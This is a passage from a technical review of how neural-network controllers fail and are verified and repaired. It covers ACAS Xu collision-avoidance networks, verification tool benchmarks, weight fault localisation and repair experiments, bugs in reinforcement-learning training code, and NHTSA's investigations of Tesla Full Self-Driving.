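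The first array was clearly worse than the table, partly because the table applied an abrupt penalty to "clear of conflict" in some situations, and a network of limited size is bad at reproducing sudden jumps. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output by formula, which removed most of the excess near collisions. This is good evidence that imitation errors can cause near collisions. But the table had nearly as many near collisions as the final array, so a perfect copy of it would not be safe either. In some encounters the network did better than the table, which uses the scores of the nearest stored situation, so its advice changes in steps.

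These are averages over noisy encounters, so they don't show what the table would have done in Bak and Tran's four encounters. Replaying each of the four with the table in control would show this. Bak and Tran compared the networks with random simulation, but not with the table.

The fourth encounter gives a more specific reason to suspect the networks. One of their inputs is the direction of the intruder, as an angle from −180° to 180°. When the intruder is almost directly behind, a slight change in its direction can make this input jump from one end of its range to the other, for example from −179.9° to 179.9°. The system reversed its command exactly when this jump occurred, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause of the near collision.

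Christensen and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained networks to copy the tables from simplified, open-source versions of the system. The error rate was 10 to 100 times higher for horizontal advice, which uses two angles as inputs, than for vertical advice, which uses none. They think the jump is a likely reason, but the horizontal networks also had far fewer table entries to learn from. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which don't jump. They have not yet tested this.

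A reversal at this point is also not necessarily an error. A controller that always turns away from the intruder's side has to change direction when the intruder crosses behind its aircraft from one side to the other. If the table also reversed there, a network that copied the table more accurately would still reverse.

Christensen and colleagues also built a controller that rules out copying errors at the table's grid points. They run each network on every entry of its table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small second table. The controller checks the small table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't listed there. In their best designs, the network handles at least 97% of the entries. If such a system still let two aircraft come too close while moving from grid point to grid point, the fault would have to be in the original table, which the method assumes is correct.

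### What current programs can verify

Sasaki and colleagues compared four programs on 12 plants in 2026.

| Result | Plants |
|---|---|
| Requirement proved | Cruise control, a cart with a swinging weight, a simple steered car, a single pendulum, a rotating rigid body, a quadrotor, a robot avoiding an obstacle |
| Violation proved | An aeroplane |
| Proved in some cases and violated in others | Vertical collision avoidance, a double pendulum |
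| Not settled for all the required starting states | Spacecraft docking, a pole balanced on a cart |

No network in the comparison has more than about a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Programs that verify only the network, not the physical system it controls, can handle much larger ones. Tran and Xiang describe one such method, which researchers had applied by 2020 to image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters.

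The pole on a cart is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 decisions, and the enclosure can grow at each one. Only one program, CORA, proved the requirement, and it did so only after the range of each of the four starting variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting states. For spacecraft docking, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the unusual requirement, in which the speed limit depends on the distance. Another program, JuliaReach, could prove docking safe only for half the range of starting speeds.

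Many of the successful proofs also cover only a narrow range of conditions. In the cruise-control task, the ego car's starting speed varies by 0.2 m/s and the run lasts five seconds. The steered car starts within a square 0.05 units wide. A proof for such a small region may not show whether a car that starts just outside it is safe.

How a network is trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. The obstacle-avoiding robot has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

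Progress has been slow. The programs verified essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. The control envelopes of Teuber and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty because they don't require following the network through every step.

A proven violation is not always the controller's fault. In the vertical collision avoidance task, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and is descending. The difference in altitude must stay above 100 ft for the next ten seconds. If the aircraft is descending at 28.5 ft/s, even the strongest upward acceleration the task allows, a third of gravity, leaves it at most 97 ft above the intruder after two seconds, so no advice could have met the requirement. The same is true for part of the starting range at 25.5 ft/s. At that moment the intruder is still more than 20 seconds away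 horizontally, so the violation is not yet a near collision.

### Proving that a failure repeats

A simulated failure could be an artefact of the computer's rounding. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard rule this out for controllers that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They look for runs that return to their starting state and therefore repeat forever without settling at the target.

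Enclosures would eventually fail to follow such a run. For a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, the bounds became too wide to prove how badly the controller performed on long runs. Cyranka and colleagues therefore treat all the states in the loop as unknowns in one system of equations, in which each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. They get an approximate solution from a simulation, then prove, with bounds on every rounding error, that an exact solution lies close to it. Since the run repeats this finite loop forever, proving that the loop exists covers the whole run.

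With this method, Cyranka and colleagues proved that a published formula for controlling the pendulum, which does well on average, can leave it swinging forever. They also proved that loops exist when the deep network controls the cart, apparently the first such proof for a deep network controller. Those loops stay fairly close to the target and are much less harmful. In the pendulum tests, the formula was also more sensitive to the simulator than the network was. When they changed only the numerical method that calculates the motion, the formula's average score fell from −150 to −703, while the network's rose from −149 to −138.

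### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to the equations it uses, and small differences in those equations can change the result. In the 2026 comparison, three programs proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, showed a violation because it can only model a controller that updates its command continuously.

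Bak and Tran's proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs. Engineers could make it apply to the aircraft by adding the same rounding to the on-board software, probably with a small loss of performance. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on at 1,100 ft/s each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,200 ft between checks, so they can cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone without a check falling inside it. Starting the same encounter a fraction of a second earlier would usually put a check inside the zone, so the proof probably covers most such cases, though this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that a standard extension would close the gap.

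Their model also omits some of the real system's software. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu combines the scores for several possible states to allow for sensor error, and adjusts the scores before it chooses an advisory. Either step can change the command. A manoeuvring intruder or a pilot who responds late would also change the encounter.

Perception is a larger gap. All the controllers in the 2026 comparison receive the plant's state as exact numbers. If a controller works from camera images, a proof has to cover every image the camera could produce in each state, and nobody has equations for how a wet road looks at dusk. Engineers can assume a limit on the perception error and verify the controller for every error within it, but they need separate evidence that the limit holds. They also need evidence about the hardware, because most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic,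 commands that arrive on time, and brakes or control surfaces that respond as the equations predict.

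## Experiments that damage, locate and repair weights

A counterexample or a failed proof doesn't show which part of a network is at fault. The weights are an obvious place to look, because together they determine every command. Lyu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on repairing controllers, assume that failures come from a few badly tuned parts of the network and that changing only those parts will fix the failures. If they are right, an engineer could repair a cruise controller by adjusting ten of its 450 weights. A fault spread across the whole network would probably require retraining.

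This assumption is hard to test on a badly trained network because nobody knows which of its weights are wrong. Researchers therefore damage a few weights in a working controller and check whether a program can find and repair them.

### Damaging a working controller

In 2025, Lyu and colleagues did this on a large scale to test Tactical, a program that looks for faulty neurons. They used four of the plants from the simulation searches (cruise control, fuel control, the water tank and the steam condenser) and trained two networks for each. Two of the plants have two requirements, which makes 12 combinations of network and requirement. In every combination, the undamaged network passed all 100 tests. They then damaged one weight at a time:

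1. Replace the weight with a random value between the network's lowest and highest weights.
2. Run the 100 tests.
3. Keep the damaged controller if it passes between 10% and 90% of them. Otherwise try another value, up to 20 times.

This produced 532 controllers with one damaged weight. Merging these gave another 1,750 with two damaged weights and 1,222 with three, for a total of 3,504.

Only about one in ten of the 5,225 candidate weights in the 12 combinations produced a usable fault. For the rest, every value tried left the controller passing either nearly all the tests or hardly any. One bad weight can therefore make a working controller fail, but most weights probably don't do this on their own.

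Lyu and colleagues kept a merged controller only if it passed fewer tests than the controllers they had merged. This rule excludes faults that partly cancel each other out, though such faults could well occur in a badly trained network.

### Finding the damaged neurons

Tactical adapts a method for finding faulty lines in ordinary code, which looks for lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. It works as follows:

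1. Run every test and record the output of every neuron.
2. If a run violates the requirement, find the moment when the violation starts and ignore everything after it, because only earlier commands can have caused it.
3. Decide whether each neuron was active in the part of the run that remains. Tactical has eight definitions of "active", adapted from the criteria in FalsifAI. One of them requires the neuron's output to rise by a certain amount within a set time.
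4. Count the failing and passing tests in which each neuron was active.
5. Turn the counts into a score and list the neurons with the highest scores.

The formula that worked best in step 5, called Tarantula, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_f/F}{a_f/F + a_p/P},$$

where $a_f$ and $a_p$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests in which the neuron was active, and $F$ and $P$ are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Here are four invented neurons from a controller that fails 20 tests and passes 80.

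| Neuron | Active in failing tests | Active in passing tests | Tarantula score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| C | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 |
| D | 1 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0) = 1.00 |

Neuron A is a sensible suspect. Neuron B is always active, so its activity doesn't help explain why some tests fail. Op2, the formula that did worst in the experiments, is $a_f - a_p/(P+1)$. It takes little account of passing tests, so it gives neuron B 19.0 and neuron A only 17.8. Tarantula's weakness is that it ranks neuron D first on the evidence of a single test.

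A high score also shows only a correlation between a neuron's activity and violations. In cruise control, the gap is short before most violations, so an undamaged neuron that responds to a short gap will be active before most of them. The fault could instead be in neuron C, if C normally triggers braking and the damage keeps it inactive.

Lyu and colleagues used 716 of the damaged controllers to choose Tactical's settings and the other 2,788 to test it. Each score below is in effect the average share of damaged neurons that Tactical finds as its list grows from one neuron to 20% of the network. A random list should score about 0.10. The table shows results for two definitions of "active". Under the one that did best overall, a neuron is active when its output rises. Under the other, it is active when its output is among the highest in its layer.

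| Plant and number of weights | Requirement | Rise in output | Among highest in layer | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 300 | Always keep distance and speed limit | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control, 300 | Restore distance within 5 s | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control, 450 | Always keep distance and speed limit | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Cruise control, 450 | Restore distance within 5 s | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
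| Fuel control, 450 | Stay within 20% of reference | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, 450 | Return to within 10% in 1.5 s | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, 675 | Stay within 20% of reference | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Fuel control, 675 | Return to within 10% in 1.5 s | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Water tank, 50 | Stay near desired level | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Water tank, 450 | Stay near desired level | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
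| Steam condenser, 300 | Hold pressure | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Steam condenser, 675 | Hold pressure | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Averaged over the 12 rows, the best definition scores 0.21. So Tactical found about twice as many damaged neurons as a random list, but still missed about four in five. (Each score is an average over seven formulas, so Tarantula alone should do somewhat better.)

On the larger condenser network, the definition that was best overall scored 0.0997, no better than the random list (0.1009), and two other definitions also scored 0.0997. Nearly every neuron probably met these definitions in every test, as neuron B did, so Tactical had nothing to rank them by. The definition that requires a neuron to be among the highest in its layer still worked, probably because only a few neurons can meet it at any moment. An engineer with a new controller wouldn't know in advance which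 definition to use.

### Searching for better weights

Once an engineer has a list of suspects, Lyu and colleagues' ContrRep searches for better values for them. It uses differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a whole population of candidates at once:

1. Create a set of candidates. Each one gives every suspect weight a new value between half and twice its current value.
2. Put each candidate's values into the network, run all the tests, and score the candidate by its correctness measure.
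3. Make new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keep those that score better than the ones they would replace.
4. Repeat for 50 generations and return the best candidate.

With ten suspect weights there are 50 candidates, so one repair takes 250,000 simulated runs.

To test ContrRep, Lyu and colleagues damaged ten random weights in each of four working controllers. They kept only damage that reduced the correctness measure below 60%, and the four damaged controllers scored between 20% and 52%. They then gave ContrRep the exact list of damaged weights, either alone or with two or four healthy weights added to imitate an imperfect search for the damaged ones. The table shows averages over ten repairs.

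| Controller | Before repair | Damaged weights only | Two healthy weights added | Four healthy weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

Every average improved, but none reached 100%, even though ContrRep was given the exact location of the damage. Judging by Tactical's results, a list of suspect weights produced in practice would be much less reliable than the lists used here.

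The repairs also broke some tests that the damaged controllers had passed. This almost never happened in cruise control, but in fuel control the repairs broke up to 36% of the passing tests. With two healthy weights added, for example, the larger fuel network gained about 21 tests and lost about 12. ContrRep has no reason to avoid this, because the correctness measure counts only how many tests pass. (The 36% comes from the same network with four healthy weights added. The published shares of fixed and broken tests for that case imply a correctness measure of about 46%, which doesn't match the 59.6% in the table.)

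A faster version uses robustness values to skip tests. It starts with the failing test that was closest to passing, and if a candidate still fails it, assumes the candidate would fail all the harder ones. Among the passing tests, it starts with the one that was closest to failing, and as soon as a candidate passes one, assumes it would pass all the safer ones. For the larger cruise-control network, this cut the number of runs from 250,000 to about 40,000. The repairs were usually somewhat worse, partly because changing the weights can affect a test that once had plenty of margin.

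### Repairs that leave the damage in place

A successful repair doesn't show that the repaired weights were the faulty ones. Suppose one neuron in a cruise-control network multiplies the shortfall in the gap by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the result by 0.1, so the car brakes at 0.05 m/s² for every metre of shortfall. If damage halves the first weight to 0.25, the car brakes half as hard as it should. Doubling the second weight to 0.2 restores the correct braking for every shortfall. An engineer who allowed the search to change only the second weight would get a perfect repair, and might conclude that the second weight had been faulty.

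In the ContrRep experiment, the repairs almost certainly improved the networks without undoing all the damage. ContrRep can set a weight to anything from half to double its damaged value, but it can't change the weight's sign, and the damage often does. If a weight of 0.4 becomes −0.3, ContrRep can only choose a value between −0.6 and −0.15. If the weights are spread evenly around zero, all ten damaged weights keep their original signs only about one time in a thousand. The limit on how far each weight can move may also be one reason the repairs were only partial.

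Adding healthy weights to the list improved the repair in two of the four controllers. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to ContrRep using a larger population, and therefore more candidates, for a longer list. The healthy weights may also have given ContrRep more ways to compensate. Repeating the experiment with the same number of candidates for every list would help separate the two explanations.

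### Controllers that training left faulty

Deliberately damaged controllers have a few local faults because researchers put them there. Lyu and colleagues' 2025 study included a stronger test of the assumption that faults are local, using six controllers whose faults came from training alone. The researchers tried different network sizes and training algorithms until they had a faulty network for each of six requirements. These networks passed 53% to 89% of their tests. Tactical then selected suspicious neurons, and ContrRep adjusted all of those neurons' weights. Afterwards, all six networks passed every test, as did 12 deliberately damaged controllers that had initially passed 12% to 85%.

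These results are much better than those of the 2024 experiment, where ContrRep had a perfect list of suspects. The 12 damaged controllers had only one to three faults each instead of ten, which makes them easier to repair. The search could also change more weights. In a network with 15 neurons per layer, a neuron has 15 incoming weights from the previous layer, so three suspicious neurons give the search 45 weights to adjust.

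Lyu and colleagues conclude that the neurons Tactical identified are useful targets for repair, but they don't report what happens when the same number of randomly chosen neurons are repaired. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the identified neurons were better targets than others. If repairing random neurons also led to 100%, the experiment would show that these networks are easy to adjust, but not that a few neurons had been at fault.

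The faults may have come from missing training data rather than from a few weights. A network trained on recordings without hard braking has no examples of it to copy, and its behaviour when hard braking is needed depends on all its weights. Changing a few weights might still make it brake, but the missing data would be the cause of the failure, and the engineer could expect another network trained on the same recordings to fail in the same way.

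The perfect scores also come from the tests that guided the repair. ContrRep tried about 2,000 versions of each network and returned the one that passed the most tests. An unsafe version can pass 100 random tests by luck, and among 2,000 versions a few could easily do so. The 2024 experiment has the same problem. Neither study describes running the repaired controllers on new tests.

### Repairing commands and retraining

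An earlier method did use new tests. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, don't look for faulty weights. They correct the commands in failed runs and train the network again on the corrected runs:

1. Run the system on 10,000 random inputs and collect the runs that violate the requirement.
2. For each one, search for a patch, which is a stretch of replacement commands that makes the run safe and differs as little as possible from the original commands. In cruise control, a patch might make the car start braking earlier.
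3. Run the system again with the patch. If there is another violation, patch that too.
4. Add the corrected run to the training data, and retrain the whole network.

The search usually finds several safe patches. AutoRepair can use the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, the one closest to the original commands, or a random one. The table shows the share of 1,000 new tests that each network passed.

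| Network | Before repair | Only just safe | Closest to original | Random safe patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, layers of 10 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control, layers of 30 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control, layers of 15 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control, layers of 30 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank, layers of 5 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
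| Water tank, layers of 15 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The repaired networks did about as well on the new tests as on the 10,000 inputs that AutoRepair had used, and never more than 0.9 percentage points worse, so the improvements carried over to new inputs of the same kind. AutoRepair used 100 times as many tests as ContrRep, so this doesn't show that ContrRep's repairs would work equally well on new inputs. The new tests were also random, and a falsification search might still find violations that 1,000 random tests miss.

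Six of the 18 repairs made the network worse. In the worst case, a cruise controller that had passed 97.4% of the new tests passed only 76.0% after retraining. Lyu and colleagues suggest poor retraining as one possible cause. Retraining the same network without the corrected runs would have shown how much of the damage came from the retraining itself. An engineer could have avoided the bad repairs by trying all three ways of choosing a patch and keeping the network that did best on the original 10,000 inputs. In all six rows, the network kept would have been an improved one.

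AutoRepair assumes that the controller's commands caused the violations. It also provides no evidence on whether a few bad weights are responsible, because retraining can change every weight.

### Protecting what already works

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) point out in *Safe-by-Repair* that changing even a few neurons usually affects a network's commands everywhere, including in situations that it handled correctly. For example, the same weights help to produce the commands at gaps of 20 m and 60 m, so changing them to correct one command can alter the other.

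A special kind of ReLU network, the two-level lattice, avoids much of this problem. Like any ReLU network, it is made of linear pieces, but each piece has its own set of weights. An engineer can therefore find the piece that gives the wrong command and change only that one, under constraints that keep a previously verified set of states safe. The method was demonstrated on a simple model of a four-wheeled car. Each repair corrects the command at one known state from which the original controller would have reached an unsafe state in the next step. A fault in a two-level lattice can be local because of the network's architecture, which the fully connected networks that Tactical and ContrRep work on don't share.

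Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, protect correct behaviour in ordinary networks. Their method, called ISAR, works like this:

1. Divide the possible starting states into small regions, and use a verification program to find the regions that are provably safe.
2. Simulate runs from sample states in every region. Start the repair with the failing region that is closest to succeeding.
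3. Add a little random noise to all the network's weights. Keep the change if it improves a score and every run from a protected region still succeeds. The method also accepts some slightly worse scores, to avoid getting stuck.
4. Once a region's sample runs all succeed, protect that region too and move on to the next one.
5. At the end, run the verification program again.

The score adds the average robustness value in the region under repair to a penalty term for the protected regions:

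$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \in \text{failing}} \rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{s \in \text{protected}} \log \rho(s).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the robustness value of the run from starting state $s$, $K$ and $N$ are the numbers of sample states, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of protection. The logarithm falls steeply near zero. When a protected run's robustness drops from 5 to 4, the logarithm falls by only 0.2, but a drop from 1.1 to 0.1 lowers it by 2.4. The search can therefore use up spare margin with little penalty, but the penalty grows sharply as a run approaches a violation.

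Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe, and on the standard problem of a car that must climb out of a valley. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car, and every region already proved safe stayed provably safe. When they removed the protection for those regions, 9 of them for the vehicle and 29 for the car were no longer verified as safe after the repairs.

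The final proofs cover every starting state in the protected regions, which is stronger evidence than any number of new tests. The evidence for the repaired regions is weaker, because a region counts as repaired if 100 sample runs succeed, even when the verification program can't prove it safe. One pass of proofs over all the regions takes roughly 200 hours of processor time for the vehicle and 500 for the car, even though both networks have only two small hidden layers.

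Restricting a repair to part of the network can help very little. Two of the methods that Lu and colleagues compared with ISAR train the network to copy a safe controller, one by changing only the last layer and the other by changing all the layers. For the car, changing only the last layer lost the proof of safety for 89.1% of the verified regions, and changing all the layers lost it for 91.3%. The safe controller had provided only two successful runs to copy, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would do with better data. Some of the lost regions may also still be safe, because the verification program can't prove every safe region safe. For the underwater vehicle, with far more data, neither method lost the proof for any region.

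Another way to limit a repair is to change the controller only in part of the plant's range. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies this when new obstacles appear after engineers have proved a controller safe. It reports repair times of 11 to 68 seconds for eight obstacles in two test systems. Retraining the controller and its proof from scratch worked for only two of the eight and took more than 20 minutes each time. The original training didn't cause the problem in these cases, since the obstacles didn't exist yet.

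### Locating the fault in commands

Causal repair also does not use the controller's weights. It searches a table of the controller's inputs and commands for the smallest change that would have prevented a violation. Lu and colleagues then replace the controller with one that follows the corrected table.

Tactical only observes which neurons are active before a violation, so it can misidentify a healthy neuron that responds to danger as the cause. Causal repair changes the commands and checks whether the violation disappears. Lu and colleagues prove that if the search finds a cause, the corresponding repair will eliminate the violation under analysis, but the new commands could still cause problems on a different run.

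The result shows which commands are wrong but not which weights produced them, and many different changes to the weights could correct the same commands. An engineer could use the corrected table as the controller, but tables grow quickly with the number of sensor readings. Five readings with ten ranges each require 100,000 entries. To get a network instead, the engineer would have to train one on the corrected commands, but in AutoRepair's experiments that kind of retraining sometimes caused more violations than it removed.

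## Records from engineering practice and deployed systems

Researchers cannot rerun a crash on a public road with different controller commands, as they can in simulation. The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of design files, bug reports and accident records, and most of it was not collected to find out why a controller failed.

### Limits on a controller's output

*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* examined the controllers in 62 publicly available Simulink models, 31 conventional and 31 AI-enabled. Ten of the conventional controllers (32%) had at least one block from the category that includes saturation blocks and rate limiters, compared with four of the AI-enabled ones (13%). Saturation blocks keep a command between a minimum and a maximum value, and rate limiters restrict how fast a command can change.

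Saturation blocks and rate limiters can reduce an extreme command before it reaches the actuator. Suppose a cruise-control network receives an unfamiliar reading and outputs 6 m/s² for one cycle when it should output 0. A saturation block with the usual range of −3 to 2 m/s² passes on 2 m/s². A rate limiter that allows a change of 0.5 m/s² per cycle passes on 0.5 m/s². With neither block, the engine receives the full 6 m/s² command.

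A limit doesn't detect wrong commands that fall within it, though. If the network outputs 2 m/s² when the car should be braking, the saturation block passes the command unchanged. The rate limiter can make things worse, because going from 2 m/s² to full braking then takes ten cycles, or one second.

The gap between 32% and 13% also looks different when the controllers are split by type.

| Type of controller | Models | Models with a block from the category |
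|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| MPC | 6 | 0 |
| Other conventional | 14 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic (rules with degrees of truth) | 5 | 2 |

All 23 reinforcement learning models use the same standard template, so they are closer to one observation than to 23. Half of the other eight AI-enabled models have such a block, a larger share than among the conventional models.

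The 87% of AI-enabled controllers without a separate block from the category may still limit the commands they send to the actuator. None of the six MPC controllers has such a block, but MPC can account for limits when it computes a command. A network can also have a limit built in, like the cruise-control network whose last two layers keep its command in range. The study left out blocks in the plant model, where an engineer may have put the actuator's limits. The category also includes blocks for other purposes, such as friction.

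This means a reviewer often can't see the limit. The literature on AI-enabled controllers that the study surveyed deals with limits during training, for example through reward penalties. A penalty makes an extreme command less likely but, unlike a saturation block, doesn't rule it out.

Thirteen practitioners also viewed screenshots of 12 of the models. They rated the category's importance at 3.1 out of 5 for AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 for conventional ones, although fewer AI-enabled models contain such blocks. The study suggests that they mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits, and that reviewers could therefore overestimate how well a controller is protected. Another possible explanation is that they thought a neural network needs limits more than a conventional controller does. Eight of the 13 did not recognise that a neural network was controlling the steam condenser, because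 conventional blocks surrounded the network.

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares two versions of each of eight systems, one with a conventional controller and one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the learned versions had 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections. The extra blocks and connections give engineers more places to make a mistake, but these counts aren't evidence of actual mistakes.

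### Bugs in training programs

A controller can also be faulty because of a bug in the program that trained it. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, looked for such bugs in 761 public reports. These were questions with an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, and closed issues from the GitHub pages of four reinforcement learning packages.

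They then read all 761 and discarded those about ordinary programming errors or bugs in the packages themselves, and those with no clear cause. That left 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types. Finally, they asked 19 developers and researchers whether they had come across each type.

| Fault in the training program | Had come across it | Had come across it and called it major |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation doesn't advance after an action | 37% | 16% |
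| Program misses the end of a run | 58% | 26% |
| Simulation doesn't reset between runs | 63% | 11% |
| No exploration of untried actions | 89% | 79% |
| Too much or too little exploration | 89% | 58% |
| Wrong rule for learning from experience | 89% | 58% |
| Network updates too frequent or too rare | 84% | 58% |
| Wrong or missing network update | 84% | 58% |
| Wrong calculation of gradients | 68% | 32% |
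| Output layer that doesn't suit the task | 47% | 16% |
| Output function with the wrong range | 58% | 21% |

Most of these faults make a network learn badly, so the developer is likely to notice. In one of the reports, a program meant to learn to balance a pole got stuck at a low score because it always chose the action its network rated highest and never tried others. A cruise controller whose output function can't produce negative numbers would never brake, and the first test drive would reveal that.

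A bug that leaves the score high is more dangerous. With the MathWorks cruise-control reward, for example, the main deterrent to crashing is that the drive ends when the gap to the lead car reaches zero. If a bug lets the drive continue, a simulated car that has driven into the lead car can match its speed and keep earning full reward. The network could finish training with an excellent score and almost no incentive to avoid collisions. A high score can also hide too little exploration. A network that has rarely tried full braking may do well on nearly every training drive, because gentle braking is usually enough.

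The 27 faults don't show how common each type is in real controllers. People ask for help with problems they have noticed, so a developer whose unsafe controller scored well would have had no reason to post. Nikanjam and colleagues left out ordinary programming errors, including mistakes such as feeding speeds in km/h to a network designed for m/s. Three survey participants raised problems with how developers define the task, including its reward, but the researchers didn't count these as faults in the program.

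Nikanjam and colleagues wrote a tool that finds some of these bugs without running the controller, by checking a training program's code against rules for the 11 types. They tested it on 21 faulty programs, six with real faults and 15 that they had created for the test. The tool found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms.

### Driving software under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using camera images, while a driver supervises and must be ready to take over. Tesla has described it as an end-to-end neural network since version 12, which reached customers in early 2024. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has two large open investigations of FSD, one into crashes in poor visibility and the other into traffic violations. Both also cover older versions, in which hand-written code controlled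 more of the driving, so some of the incidents may provide little evidence about end-to-end networks.

#### Poor visibility

NHTSA opened the visibility investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

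When glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras, FSD is supposed to detect the problem and alert the driver. In the nine crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of some of these crashes only from Tesla's answers, and in each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The driver was the fallback, but drivers need time to react and brake. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to react, the cautious estimate that Ul Haq and colleagues used, the car travels 67.5 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 39 m. The alert therefore has to come at least 4.3 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle at that speed. If it comes only one second before, the car hits the vehicle before the driver has reacted.

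In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and switch itself off, and what the car does with its brakes and steering at that point. NHTSA has not published these times. It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they had to step in.

In the same letter, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether that made FSD miss more real problems. Engineers have to balance unnecessary braking against missed problems, because a car that brakes for every patch of glare is also dangerous.

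So far the evidence points to problems with perception and the warning system more than with the choice of commands. If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, its failure to brake is weak evidence of how it responds to vehicles it does detect. Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers.

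#### Red lights and opposing lanes

The traffic investigation is more directly about control decisions. NHTSA writes in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that commands from FSD led cars to break traffic laws. The agency had 58 reports when it opened the case in October 2025, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes injured people. In at least some of the incidents, the car had stopped completely at the light and then set off again. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² travels about 7 m in 2.7 seconds, so it could be in the junction before the driver's foot reaches the brake.

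It isn't clear why the cars set off after stopping. They had responded to something at the junction, but might then have misidentified the light, followed a light meant for another lane, or identified the light correctly and gone anyway. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which would suggest a perception error in those cases. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the problem may be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but the record doesn't include the cause.

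Other reports describe FSD turning into opposing lanes, crossing double yellow lines or going straight from a turn-only lane. Some of the lane changes gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene, so NHTSA is also examining whether a driver can realistically supervise FSD when it behaves unexpectedly.

#### When driver assistance was "engaged"

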